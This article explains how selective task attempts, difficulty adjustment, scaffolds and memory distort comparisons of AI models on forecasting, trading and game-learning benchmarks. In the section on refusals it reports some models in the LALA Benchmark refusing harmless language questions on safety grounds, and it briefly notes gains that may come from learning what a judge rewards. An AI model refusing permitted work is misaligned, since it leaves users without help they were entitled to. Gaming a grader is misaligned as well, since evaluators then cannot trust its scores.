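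Counting failed runs as 50% forecasts can make a more reliable agent look like a better forecaster. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested whether agents forecast better when they keep a running summary of the evidence and their current estimate. The model Kimi K2.5 submitted forecasts on only 6.2% of the prediction-market questions without the summary and on 82.4% with it. Its score improved greatly with the summary, but failed runs without it counted as 50%, while an agent with the summary could fall back on its latest estimate. Murphy left these results out because they mixed better forecasting with fewer failures to submit.

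### Splitting a gap into task mix and success rates

When researchers know what kinds of task each model attempted, they can measure how much of a gap comes from the mix. Here is an invented example:

| | Share of attempted tasks that are easy | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78.0% |
| Model B | 40% | 92% | 35% | 57.8% |

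Model A leads by 20.2 points, although B is better at both easy and hard tasks. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder formula divides the gap in two. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to compare death rates between populations of different ages, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately developed versions for wage gaps in 1973. For kinds of task k, let a(k) and b(k) be the shares of each kind among the tasks that A and B attempted, and let p(k) and q(k) be their success rates. Then

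gap = Σ [a(k) − b(k)] × [p(k) + q(k)]/2 + Σ [p(k) − q(k)] × [a(k) + b(k)]/2.

The first sum is the contribution of task mix and the second is the contribution of skill. In the example,

task mix = (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.91 + (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.325 = +0.234

skill = (0.90 − 0.92) × 0.6 + (0.30 − 0.35) × 0.4 = −0.032.

Task mix contributes +23.4 points and skill −3.2, which add up to A's lead of 20.2.

As in an ablation, the split depends on the order of the replacements. Task mix contributes 22.8 points if B receives A's mix first and 24.0 if B receives it last. The formula averages the two orders, so its results are the Shapley values.

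Counting missing answers as failures doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the benchmark has 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, and that each model attempts 500 of the 1,000 in the proportions above:

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop missing answers | 78.0 | 57.8 | A by 20.2 |
| Count missing answers as failures | 39.0 | 28.9 | A by 10.1 |
| Apply each model's success rates to all 1,000 tasks | 60.0 | 63.5 | B by 3.5 |

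Model B is better at both easy and hard tasks, so it would lead with any mix of them. When one model is better at programming and the other at law, the leader depends on the mix, which somebody has to choose. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that questions on forecasting platforms often reflect what competitive forecasters find interesting.

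The formula's result also depends on how finely researchers sort the tasks by difficulty. If A attempted only the easiest of the hard tasks, its 30% success rate would be inflated, and the formula would treat that advantage as skill. If A had attempted no hard tasks, it would have no success rate on them, and the formula couldn't divide the gap.

### How much the questions matter

Forecasting scores depend much more on the question than on which leading model answers it. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, had seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic forecast the same 40 questions from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. Even when the models had a full briefing on each question, the question explained 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores and the model explained 0.5%. On two other sets of questions, where the writer of the briefings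 knew the outcomes, the shares were 77% and 3.2% on one set and 61% and 7.5% on the other. Murphy found 62.2% for the question and 2.7% for the method across 12 forecasting methods and 400 questions.

These figures don't mean that the models are equally good, because the shares of variance depend on which models the researchers included, as they do in comparisons of models and scaffolds. If every model answers the same questions, the questions' average difficulty cancels out of the gap between models, no matter how much of the variance question difficulty accounts for.

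If the models answer different questions, the differences between questions don't cancel out. In Murphy's data, the variance between questions is 23 times the variance between methods. If two methods each answered a separate random set of 23 questions, differences between the sets would contribute about as much to the gap as differences between the methods. Jenkins and Cardei found that questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance and models for 0.5%, so the two contributions would be about equal even at 170 questions each. They caution, though, that seven models are too few to estimate the models' share well.

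### Difficulty-adjusted scores

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores. That stopped working when new models and old ones had answered different questions, as the benchmark's developers explain (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*). They replaced it with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = (p − o)² − γ + γ̄

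Here p is the forecast, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, γ is the estimated difficulty of the question, and γ̄ is the average difficulty of all questions. A forecaster loses less for a poor forecast on a hard question and gains less from a good forecast on an easy one.

For questions from prediction markets, γ is the market's own squared error, (m − o)², where m is the market price read as a probability. Suppose one event had a market price of 90% and happened, so γ is 0.01, and another had a price of 60% and didn't happen, so γ is 0.36. Forecaster A answers only the first question and predicts 85%, and forecaster B answers only the second and predicts 50%. Their plain Brier scores are 0.0225 and 0.25, so A looks much better. Subtracting γ gives 0.0125 for A and −0.11 for B, so A did slightly worse than the market and B did much better. Adding γ̄ raises both scores by the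 same amount.

Questions that ForecastBench generates from data, such as share prices, have no market price. For these it estimates difficulty from all the forecasters' scores with a two-way model:

score = overall average + effect of the forecaster + effect of the question + error.

This works like the Rasch formula, but uses scores instead of successes and failures. If lower scores are better and A scores 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, question 2 is harder by 0.10. If B answers only question 2 and scores 0.15, B is better than A by 0.05, even though both average 0.15.

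Researchers need shared questions to estimate these effects. GPT-4.5 has answered none of the questions that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, answered in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues therefore compare the two through other models that share questions with each. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that this is partly an extrapolation rather than a direct match. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but Bastani and colleagues list the same limitation.

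Murphy's data show how much such an extrapolation can depend on the models in between. The table gives the Brier Index, where higher is better, for four forecasting systems on questions from 26 October and 9 November 2025. Two of the systems submitted forecasts for only one of the dates:

| System | October questions | November questions |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 |
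| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | none |
| Foresight-32B | none | 69.3 |

Grok scores 1.2 points higher than Foresight. Compared with Murphy's agent on the same questions, Grok is 1.4 points behind and Foresight is 5.6 behind, which puts Grok 4.2 ahead of Foresight. Compared with Cassi, Grok is 0.5 behind and Foresight is 1.5 behind, so Grok's lead is only 1.0. The October questions look harder than the November ones based on Murphy's agent's scores, and about equally hard based on Cassi's.

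The adjustment for market questions also favours forecasters who answer harder questions. It subtracts the market's full error, but Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's error on a question rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's error rises by only 0.067. If the market's error is 0.05 higher on one forecaster's questions than on another's, an average forecaster gains an undeserved 0.016, nearly as much as the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the market. Dominus estimated that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their result by only 0.0006. The adjustment is still much better than none. In the developers' simulations, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score.

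Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted the adjusted scores to the Brier Index. The published index depends on γ̄, so it can change even without new forecasts. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because newly resolved questions raised the average difficulty. A new model's index therefore can't be compared with one published earlier.

### When adjustment fails

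Adjusting for difficulty accounts for how hard a question is for forecasters in general, but not for how hard it is for a particular model. This matters when factors missing from the data affect which questions each model answers.

Suppose that 100 questions all have a γ of 0.20. Model A knows a lot about 40 of them, where it would score 0.05, and little about the other 60, where it would score 0.25. It answers only the 40. Model B answers all 100 and averages 0.12. Subtracting γ gives A −0.15 and B −0.08, so A ranks first. If A had answered everything, it would have averaged 0.17 and ranked second. The recorded data don't show that A answered only the questions it knew most about, because all 100 are equally hard for the average forecaster.

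Statisticians distinguish three ways data can go missing, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three for benchmark results. Results are missing completely at random if the cause is unrelated to the tasks, such as an overloaded server. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded facts, such as the subject of a question, and adjusting for those facts can then correct for the gaps. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing results themselves, as when a model skips the questions it would get wrong.

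Researchers can rarely tell from the results alone whether gaps depend on what the missing answers would have been. In one of Jenkins and Cardei's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to forecast some questions, almost always when they had little or no background information. Jenkins and Cardei describe these gaps as plainly not random, so the two models' estimated starting accuracy applies only to the questions they answered. A later run had no gaps, which solved the problem better than any adjustment could.

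### Prediction Arena

Letting models choose their tasks can greatly change the results. In *Prediction Arena* (April 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues had six models trade real money on two prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of about 60%.

On Kalshi, every model received the same list of 29 market series and traded from 12 January to 9 March with $10,000. From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket, where they searched the whole exchange for markets themselves.

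| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return, 57 days | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.00% |

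Zhang and colleagues report average returns of −1.1% on Polymarket and −22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Polymarket figure matches the average of the table's last column, −1.14%. The Kalshi column averages −24.0%, but it covers all 57 days, and the paper's tables don't include the 9 February account values that could confirm the −22.6%.

The 22.6% loss looks somewhat too large. The average Kalshi account ended at $7,605, so it would have held about $9,830 on 9 February. It held $8,620 on 14 February, which would be a 12% loss in five days. That is possible but steep for an average of six accounts, so the 22.6% may include some earlier losses. The contrast between the exchanges doesn't depend on this figure, because the average Kalshi account lost 11.8% between 14 February and 9 March alone.

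It is unclear why the models lost less on Polymarket. They may have picked markets they understood, or Polymarket's prices may have been more favourable, and Zhang and colleagues say that their data can't fully separate the two explanations. The models also made fewer trades on Polymarket, about 17 a day between them compared with 51 on Kalshi, which may have limited their losses. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best result of the six on Polymarket because it never traded and so lost nothing. The tools also differed, since only the Polymarket agents could store plans for later trading.

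The models didn't attempt the same tasks on Kalshi either, although they all saw the same fixed list of markets. Each model chose which markets to trade, and the number of trades per model ranged from 129 to 886. Weather markets made up 71% to 97% of the positions each model held until the outcome. Grok 4.20 won 51.9% of the positions it held until the outcome and Grok 4.1 Fast won 15.4%, but each rate covers only the bets that the model chose and didn't sell early.

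A cleaner test would collect a probability from every model for every market on the list and apply the same betting rule to all the forecasts. Researchers could then measure how well a model selects markets by comparing its forecasts on the markets it picked with its forecasts on those another model picked from the same exchange.

### The Raven-Agent ablation

Another experiment kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the selection of trades. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed archived forecasts from Raven-Agent, a Polymarket trading agent they built, under five trading rules. A forecast's edge is the model's probability minus the market price. Raven-Agent's own filter rejects a trade if the market data are old, the model's confidence is low, few people are trading, or the agent already has too much money on the same event.

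| Trading rule | Forecasts traded | Brier score on traded forecasts | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast, $10 each | 58 | 0.329 | −10.7% |
| Every forecast, more money on larger edges | 58 | 0.329 | −55.5% |
| Only edges above 5 points, $10 each | 48 | 0.302 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's filter, $10 each | 42 | 0.258 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's filter, with its own bet sizes | 42 | 0.258 | +15.9% |

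The filter improves the Brier score from 0.329 to 0.258 without changing any forecasts. That 0.071 improvement is about six times Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in Bench to the Future 2. If a leaderboard scored one agent on all its forecasts and another only on the forecasts it traded on, the second could look far better even if both made identical forecasts. Both 0.329 and 0.258 are worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 50%.

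The filter removed some very poor forecasts. If the events behind kept and rejected forecasts were equally likely to have resolved, the 16 rejected forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.52, so they were confident and mostly wrong. Without the filter, betting more on larger edges lost so much money because a large edge often meant the model was badly mistaken.

The evidence that the filter itself makes money is weak. With equal bets, the 95% interval for the return runs from −20.6% to +11.5% with the filter and from −24.7% to +3.2% without it. Only the version with its own bet sizes has an interval entirely above zero, from +3.8% to +30.0%. An earlier archive of 90 trades had a better Brier score, 0.188, and returned +10.9% with equal bets, but it contains no rejected forecasts, so it can't show what the filter contributed.

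### When choosing well is a skill

A model's choice of tasks is worth scoring when its users would also let it choose. A trader doesn't have to bet on every market, and a customer service agent can pass a difficult complaint to a colleague. In such work, a model that skips tasks it can't do is more useful than one that tries everything.

The score should then include the cost of mistakes and count all the available tasks. One rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a skipped task and −c for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model with probability p of being right should attempt a task only if p is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1. In the example with 1,000 tasks, model A solves 390 and fails 110, while model B solves 289 and fails 211. With c at 1, A scores 280 points and B scores 78. A company that needs all 1,000 tasks done should still prefer B, which would solve 635 of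 them, compared with 600 for A.

Task mix reflects a model's skill only if the model chose which tasks to attempt. If the evaluator's budget ran out before model B reached the easy tasks, the 23.4 points attributed to task mix are bias, and the evaluator should finish the run. Server errors also bias a comparison of models, and rerunning the failed tasks is better than dropping them or counting them as failures. For a buyer comparing whole systems, however, frequent crashes are a weakness and should lower the score.

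Refusals are harder to classify. Some models in *The LALA Benchmark* refused harmless questions about language on safety grounds, which is a failure from the user's point of view. But when a provider's filter blocks the response, the refusal is weak evidence about the model's linguistic ability, so it should count in the system's score but not in an estimate of what the model can do.

The same distinction applies to Raven-Agent. Fixed rules in the scaffold selected the 42 forecasts, so although the selection was useful to the trader, the improvement isn't evidence that the model forecasts better.

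Researchers can test whether a model chooses well by making it attempt the tasks it skipped. If a model solves 80% of the tasks it chose and 30% of equally difficult tasks it skipped, its choices evidently predict its success, and a user could rely on them. If it solves 80% of both, its choices don't predict its success. If it does worse on the skipped tasks only because they are harder for every model, a user could get the same benefit by sorting the tasks by difficulty. *JMed48k* includes a small version of this test, in which models that had declined to answer without the image had to guess.

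## Learning speed

Learning speed is how quickly a model's performance rises during a test with examples, feedback or repeated attempts. Two models' scores on the same tasks can depend on how many tries each gets. In the experiments below, the model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns has to be in its prompt or in notes that the scaffold saves.

Learning speed in this sense differs from how efficiently a model learned in training. One model may need a thousand texts to learn a chess opening and another only ten. If both know the opening when training ends, they will answer questions about it equally well, so their test scores can't show which learned more efficiently.

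### Learning curves

Education researchers describe learning with a formula much like the Rasch formula, plus a term for practice:

log-odds of success = θ + δ × T.

Here θ is the starting level, δ is the learning rate and T is the number of earlier attempts.

Suppose model A starts with a 62% success rate, which is 0.5 in log-odds, and gains 0.05 with each attempt. Model B starts at 38%, or −0.5, and gains 0.25. After five attempts, A has reached 0.5 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.75 and B has reached −0.5 + 5 × 0.25 = 0.75, so both succeed 68% of the time, and B is ahead from then on.

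The average score depends on when the test stops:

| Attempts in the test | Model A's average | Model B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.4% | 43.8% | A by 20 points |
| 6 | 65.1% | 53.0% | A by 12 points |
| 11 | 67.8% | 65.8% | A by 2 points |
| 20 | 72.2% | 79.2% | B by 7 points |

Model B does better than model A from the seventh attempt on, but its average over all attempts so far doesn't pass A's until the 13th. A benchmark that stopped after six attempts would put A, the slower learner, 12 points ahead.

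A model near 100% accuracy seems to learn slowly when researchers measure its progress in percentage points instead of log-odds.

### Learning rates in students

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, fitted this kind of curve to more than a million observations of students' work in 27 datasets. After lectures and readings, students answered about 65% of the first practice questions correctly. This starting accuracy varied widely between students, but their learning rates hardly differed. A typical student needed about seven practice attempts to reach 80%.

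In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) also found that students differed more in starting knowledge than in learning rate, using 366,127 practice attempts by 7,161 users of a study app. Each attempt added about 0.066 to a student's log-odds of answering correctly. At that rate, a student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 12 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 3. Among students with average starting knowledge, those at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed 8.3 attempts and those at the 75th needed 7.0.

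The standard deviation was 0.46 for starting knowledge and 0.012 for the learning rate. A student who starts one standard deviation behind a classmate but learns one standard deviation faster would need about 38 attempts (0.46/0.012) to catch up, more than the 30 per skill that the analysis included. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of chemistry students, also found nearly parallel learning curves.

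In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak objects that the 2023 analysis counts whatever students learn from the lectures and readings as starting knowledge, so a student who learns quickly from a lecture would seem to start with more knowledge rather than to learn faster. The learning rates in the replication may also look more similar than they are, because students practised a median of only three skills and this kind of formula pulls estimates based on little data towards the average.

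A student who is ahead at the end of a course probably started ahead, and the same could be true of a model that leads a benchmark. Finding out whether AI models also learn at similar rates requires separate experiments.

### Learning from earlier problems

*EvaLearn* (2025) tests models on 182 sequences of seven related problems, such as sliding puzzles of different sizes. In one condition, the model solves each problem separately. In another, it also receives the earlier problems in the sequence, its own answers to them, and detailed feedback from a judge.

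Five of the nine models scored higher with feedback, and the other four scored lower. On separate problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.7% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54.3%. With feedback, DeepSeek-R1 fell to 46.4% and o3-mini rose to 64.8%, putting o3-mini 18 points ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started at 28.4% and gained 7 points.

Slow learning can't explain why DeepSeek-R1's score fell, because a model that learned nothing should have scored the same. The longer prompt may have distracted it. Some of the gains may also come from learning what the judge rewards, which the feedback showed the models, rather than from learning to solve the problems.

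### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently a player works out an unfamiliar game. The foundation built 135 games, each played on a grid of colored cells. Players know which actions they can take but must discover what the actions do and how to win.

As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h / a)².

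Here a is the number of actions the model took to finish the level and h is a human baseline. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human baseline. Later levels count for more.

The human baseline comes from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, in which 458 people each had one attempt at every game they saw. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. It therefore leaves out people who got stuck, and in some games most players did not finish. In the game bp35, for example, only 2 of 14 people finished.

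In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 about 100% in September. Much of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-6 probably comes from the scaffold's memory rather than from a difference in learning speed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. At high reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

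Opus 5's score, also at high effort, predates ARC Prize's announcement that it would report both scaffolds, so it probably comes from the standard one. If so, Astra leads by 25 points when both models use the standard scaffold and by 70 when Astra uses the adapter, so about two-thirds of the larger lead would be due to memory. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with an adapter of its own.

Software written for particular games can have an even larger effect. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed after studying three other public games. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the software. The jump on tr87 reflects strategies that people supplied, not faster learning by the model.

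The grid format may also have held models back. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) translated five of the public games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, finished every level of all five in about as many steps as people. The public games are easier than the private ones used for the official score, so format is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

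Prior exposure to similar games is harder to rule out. Developers can generate thousands of lookalike games and train a model on them, and the model would then need fewer actions in a new game. Keeping the test games private prevents memorized answers but not this kind of practice. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models had similar practice for the two earlier ARC benchmarks. On one of them, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colors, although the prompt didn't mention it. Some of the rise from 0.5% to 100% could therefore come from practice in training.

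The leading scores are now too close to the maximum to compare learning speeds. GPT-6.2 has 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. The formula also caps credit at 1.15 times human efficiency, which a model reaches with about 13% fewer actions than the baseline. Astra used 52% fewer actions on average with the adapter at maximum effort. Raw action counts could still show differences between these models.

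### Repeating a game with memory

A model's score on its first attempt at a game reflects both what it learned while playing and what it already knew, so some researchers let models play the same game several times. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with unusual hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each model played the five hardest games for ten episodes each and the other 15 for five, in three independent trials.

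Eleven models ran in the same scaffold, OpenCode. The table shows four of them, with scores out of 100. The gain is the change in score from the first few episodes to the last few, and the slope is the average rise per episode.

| Model | Average score | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
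| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest average and Qwen the steepest slope. If the curves are roughly straight, Opus rose from about 50 to 73 and Qwen from about 39 to 64. If these scores are treated as success rates, both gained about 1.0 in log-odds, so Qwen learned only slightly faster on that scale. Most of Opus's lead comes from its higher starting level, as with the students. But GPT-5 Mini gained only about half as much in log-odds, so models can differ in learning rate much more than students do.

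Opus's higher starting level may reflect learning during the first episode rather than prior knowledge. A model can work out some of a game's rules in that episode, which would raise the starting point of its learning curve. Skycak makes the same objection in another setting.

Li and colleagues also tested several kinds of memory with the same models. This table gives the slopes for two of them:

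| What the model keeps between episodes | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.08 | 0.42 |
| The full record of earlier episodes | 2.87 | 4.69 |
| Its own written lessons (a method called Reflexion) | 2.93 | 3.35 |
| A prompt and program revised after each episode (EvoTest) | 2.52 | 1.01 |
| Whatever it saves in OpenCode | 5.13 | 4.24 |

Without memory, neither model improved much, so most of the improvement in the other rows depends on experience from earlier episodes. Kimi learned faster with two of the memory methods and Opus with the other two, so a researcher who tried only one method could credit either model with faster learning, depending on the method.

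Written lessons can also hurt a model's performance. After one combination failed in a game about combining ingredients into gems, EvoTest added a rule to Opus's prompt against trying many others, including one that would have worked. A full record of past attempts would have kept the evidence, so the model could have reconsidered.

The scaffolds that companies build for their own models raised the slopes further. Opus 5's slope rose from 5.13 in OpenCode to 6.59 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 3.71 to 5.66 in Codex.

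A model's score can also rise because it repeats moves that worked, without learning the rules. Li and colleagues tested for this with games that keep the same rules but change the characters, objects or layouts between episodes. In OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest score slope of seven models when the same game repeated (4.90), but ranked sixth when the game changed (2.23). Qwen 3.8 Max went from last (3.16) to first (3.57). Weaker systems sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

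The best human players had a slope of 7.33 and a higher peak score than any model. But the human record for each game is the best from 21 to 30 students, while each model's result averages three trials, so the comparison favors the humans. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares average progress through other games within the same 1,600-step budget, and there the best models closely tracked people.

### Learning over twelve hours

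Longer tasks let researchers follow improvement through a whole working day. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has agents work for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as writing software or analyzing scientific data. The agents can submit their work repeatedly and get feedback. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

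where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches and t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling. If x is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the log-odds of x equal β × ln(t / t_mid). This is the students' curve with the logarithm of time in place of the number of attempts, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount.

The size of a model's lead depends on when the test stops. GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 3.7 points after two hours and by 1.9 after twelve.

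A best-so-far score can never fall, and it tends to rise with more tries even if the agent learns nothing. One experiment measured this effect by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is the benefit of accumulated experience.

Memory could also explain why Opus 4.8 finished first, 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus could keep up to a million tokens in its prompt, compared with 256,000 for GPT-5.5. On 42 of the tasks, cutting Opus's limit to 200,000 lowered its 12-hour score by 4.4 points, so its lead might disappear if both models had the same limit.

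To compare learning speeds across model generations, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which all models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points. The gain over the next two hours doubled roughly every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. Newer models did not start with higher scores on these tasks, but they may still know techniques that help only after the first attempt.

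A fixed number of hours also favors models that make more attempts per hour, even if they learn the same amount from each attempt. Newer GPT models submitted more often, but later models also improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so faster work is probably not the whole explanation.

### A test with new rules and equal budgets

A better test of learning speed would use games written after the models' training ended, with rules that contradict common expectations. Every model would play the same number of episodes with the same action limit per episode, and the surface details would change between episodes. The testers would keep the games private and repeat each run several times.

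They would then compare three conditions. In this invented example, the scores are from the tenth episode:

| Condition | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of earlier episodes | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| Memory of earlier episodes | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Memory and the written rules | 88 | 85 | 3 |

Memory raises A's lead from 2 points to 20, so most of that lead depends on earlier experience. The written rules reduce the lead to 3, so A's main advantage is discovering the rules rather than applying them. If B had scored only 55 with the rules, its problem would have been planning. Opus 5 made this kind of planning mistake in one Learn2Play game, where it stated the rules about which hotel rooms were safe but left no safe room for a later guest.

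The testers should repeat the comparison with at least two kinds of memory, because the kind of memory can change which model learns faster. They should also fit the learning curves in log-odds and make the games hard enough that no model approaches the maximum score.

Battleday and colleagues tested models on 70 new text games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without written rules and 69 with them. Opus 5 won 50 without the rules, 32 more than Gemini. If Opus also won nearly every game with the rules, its lead would almost disappear. This suggests that Opus leads because it is better at discovering the rules, but it never played with them, and each model played most games only once.

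In that test, Opus 5 and Gemini each had a budget of $200 per game, GPT-5.5 had $100, and several open models had a 12-hour limit instead. Runs that reached a limit counted as losses.

Some benchmarks give models unequal amounts of experience by design. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents must pass each of five levels to unlock the next, and the best system clears 47.7% of the levels. A model that fails the first level gets no chance to learn from the others, so a model that starts well gets more experience as well as more points.

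Models given the same number of episodes can still use different amounts of tokens, time and money. In OpenCode, Kimi K3 used an average of 0.56 million tokens per episode of Learn2Play Bench and Claude Sonnet 5 used 0.73 million. A researcher measuring how much a model learns from each experience should fix the number of episodes. A company paying for the work may care more about how much the model learns per dollar or per hour, which can rank the same models differently.
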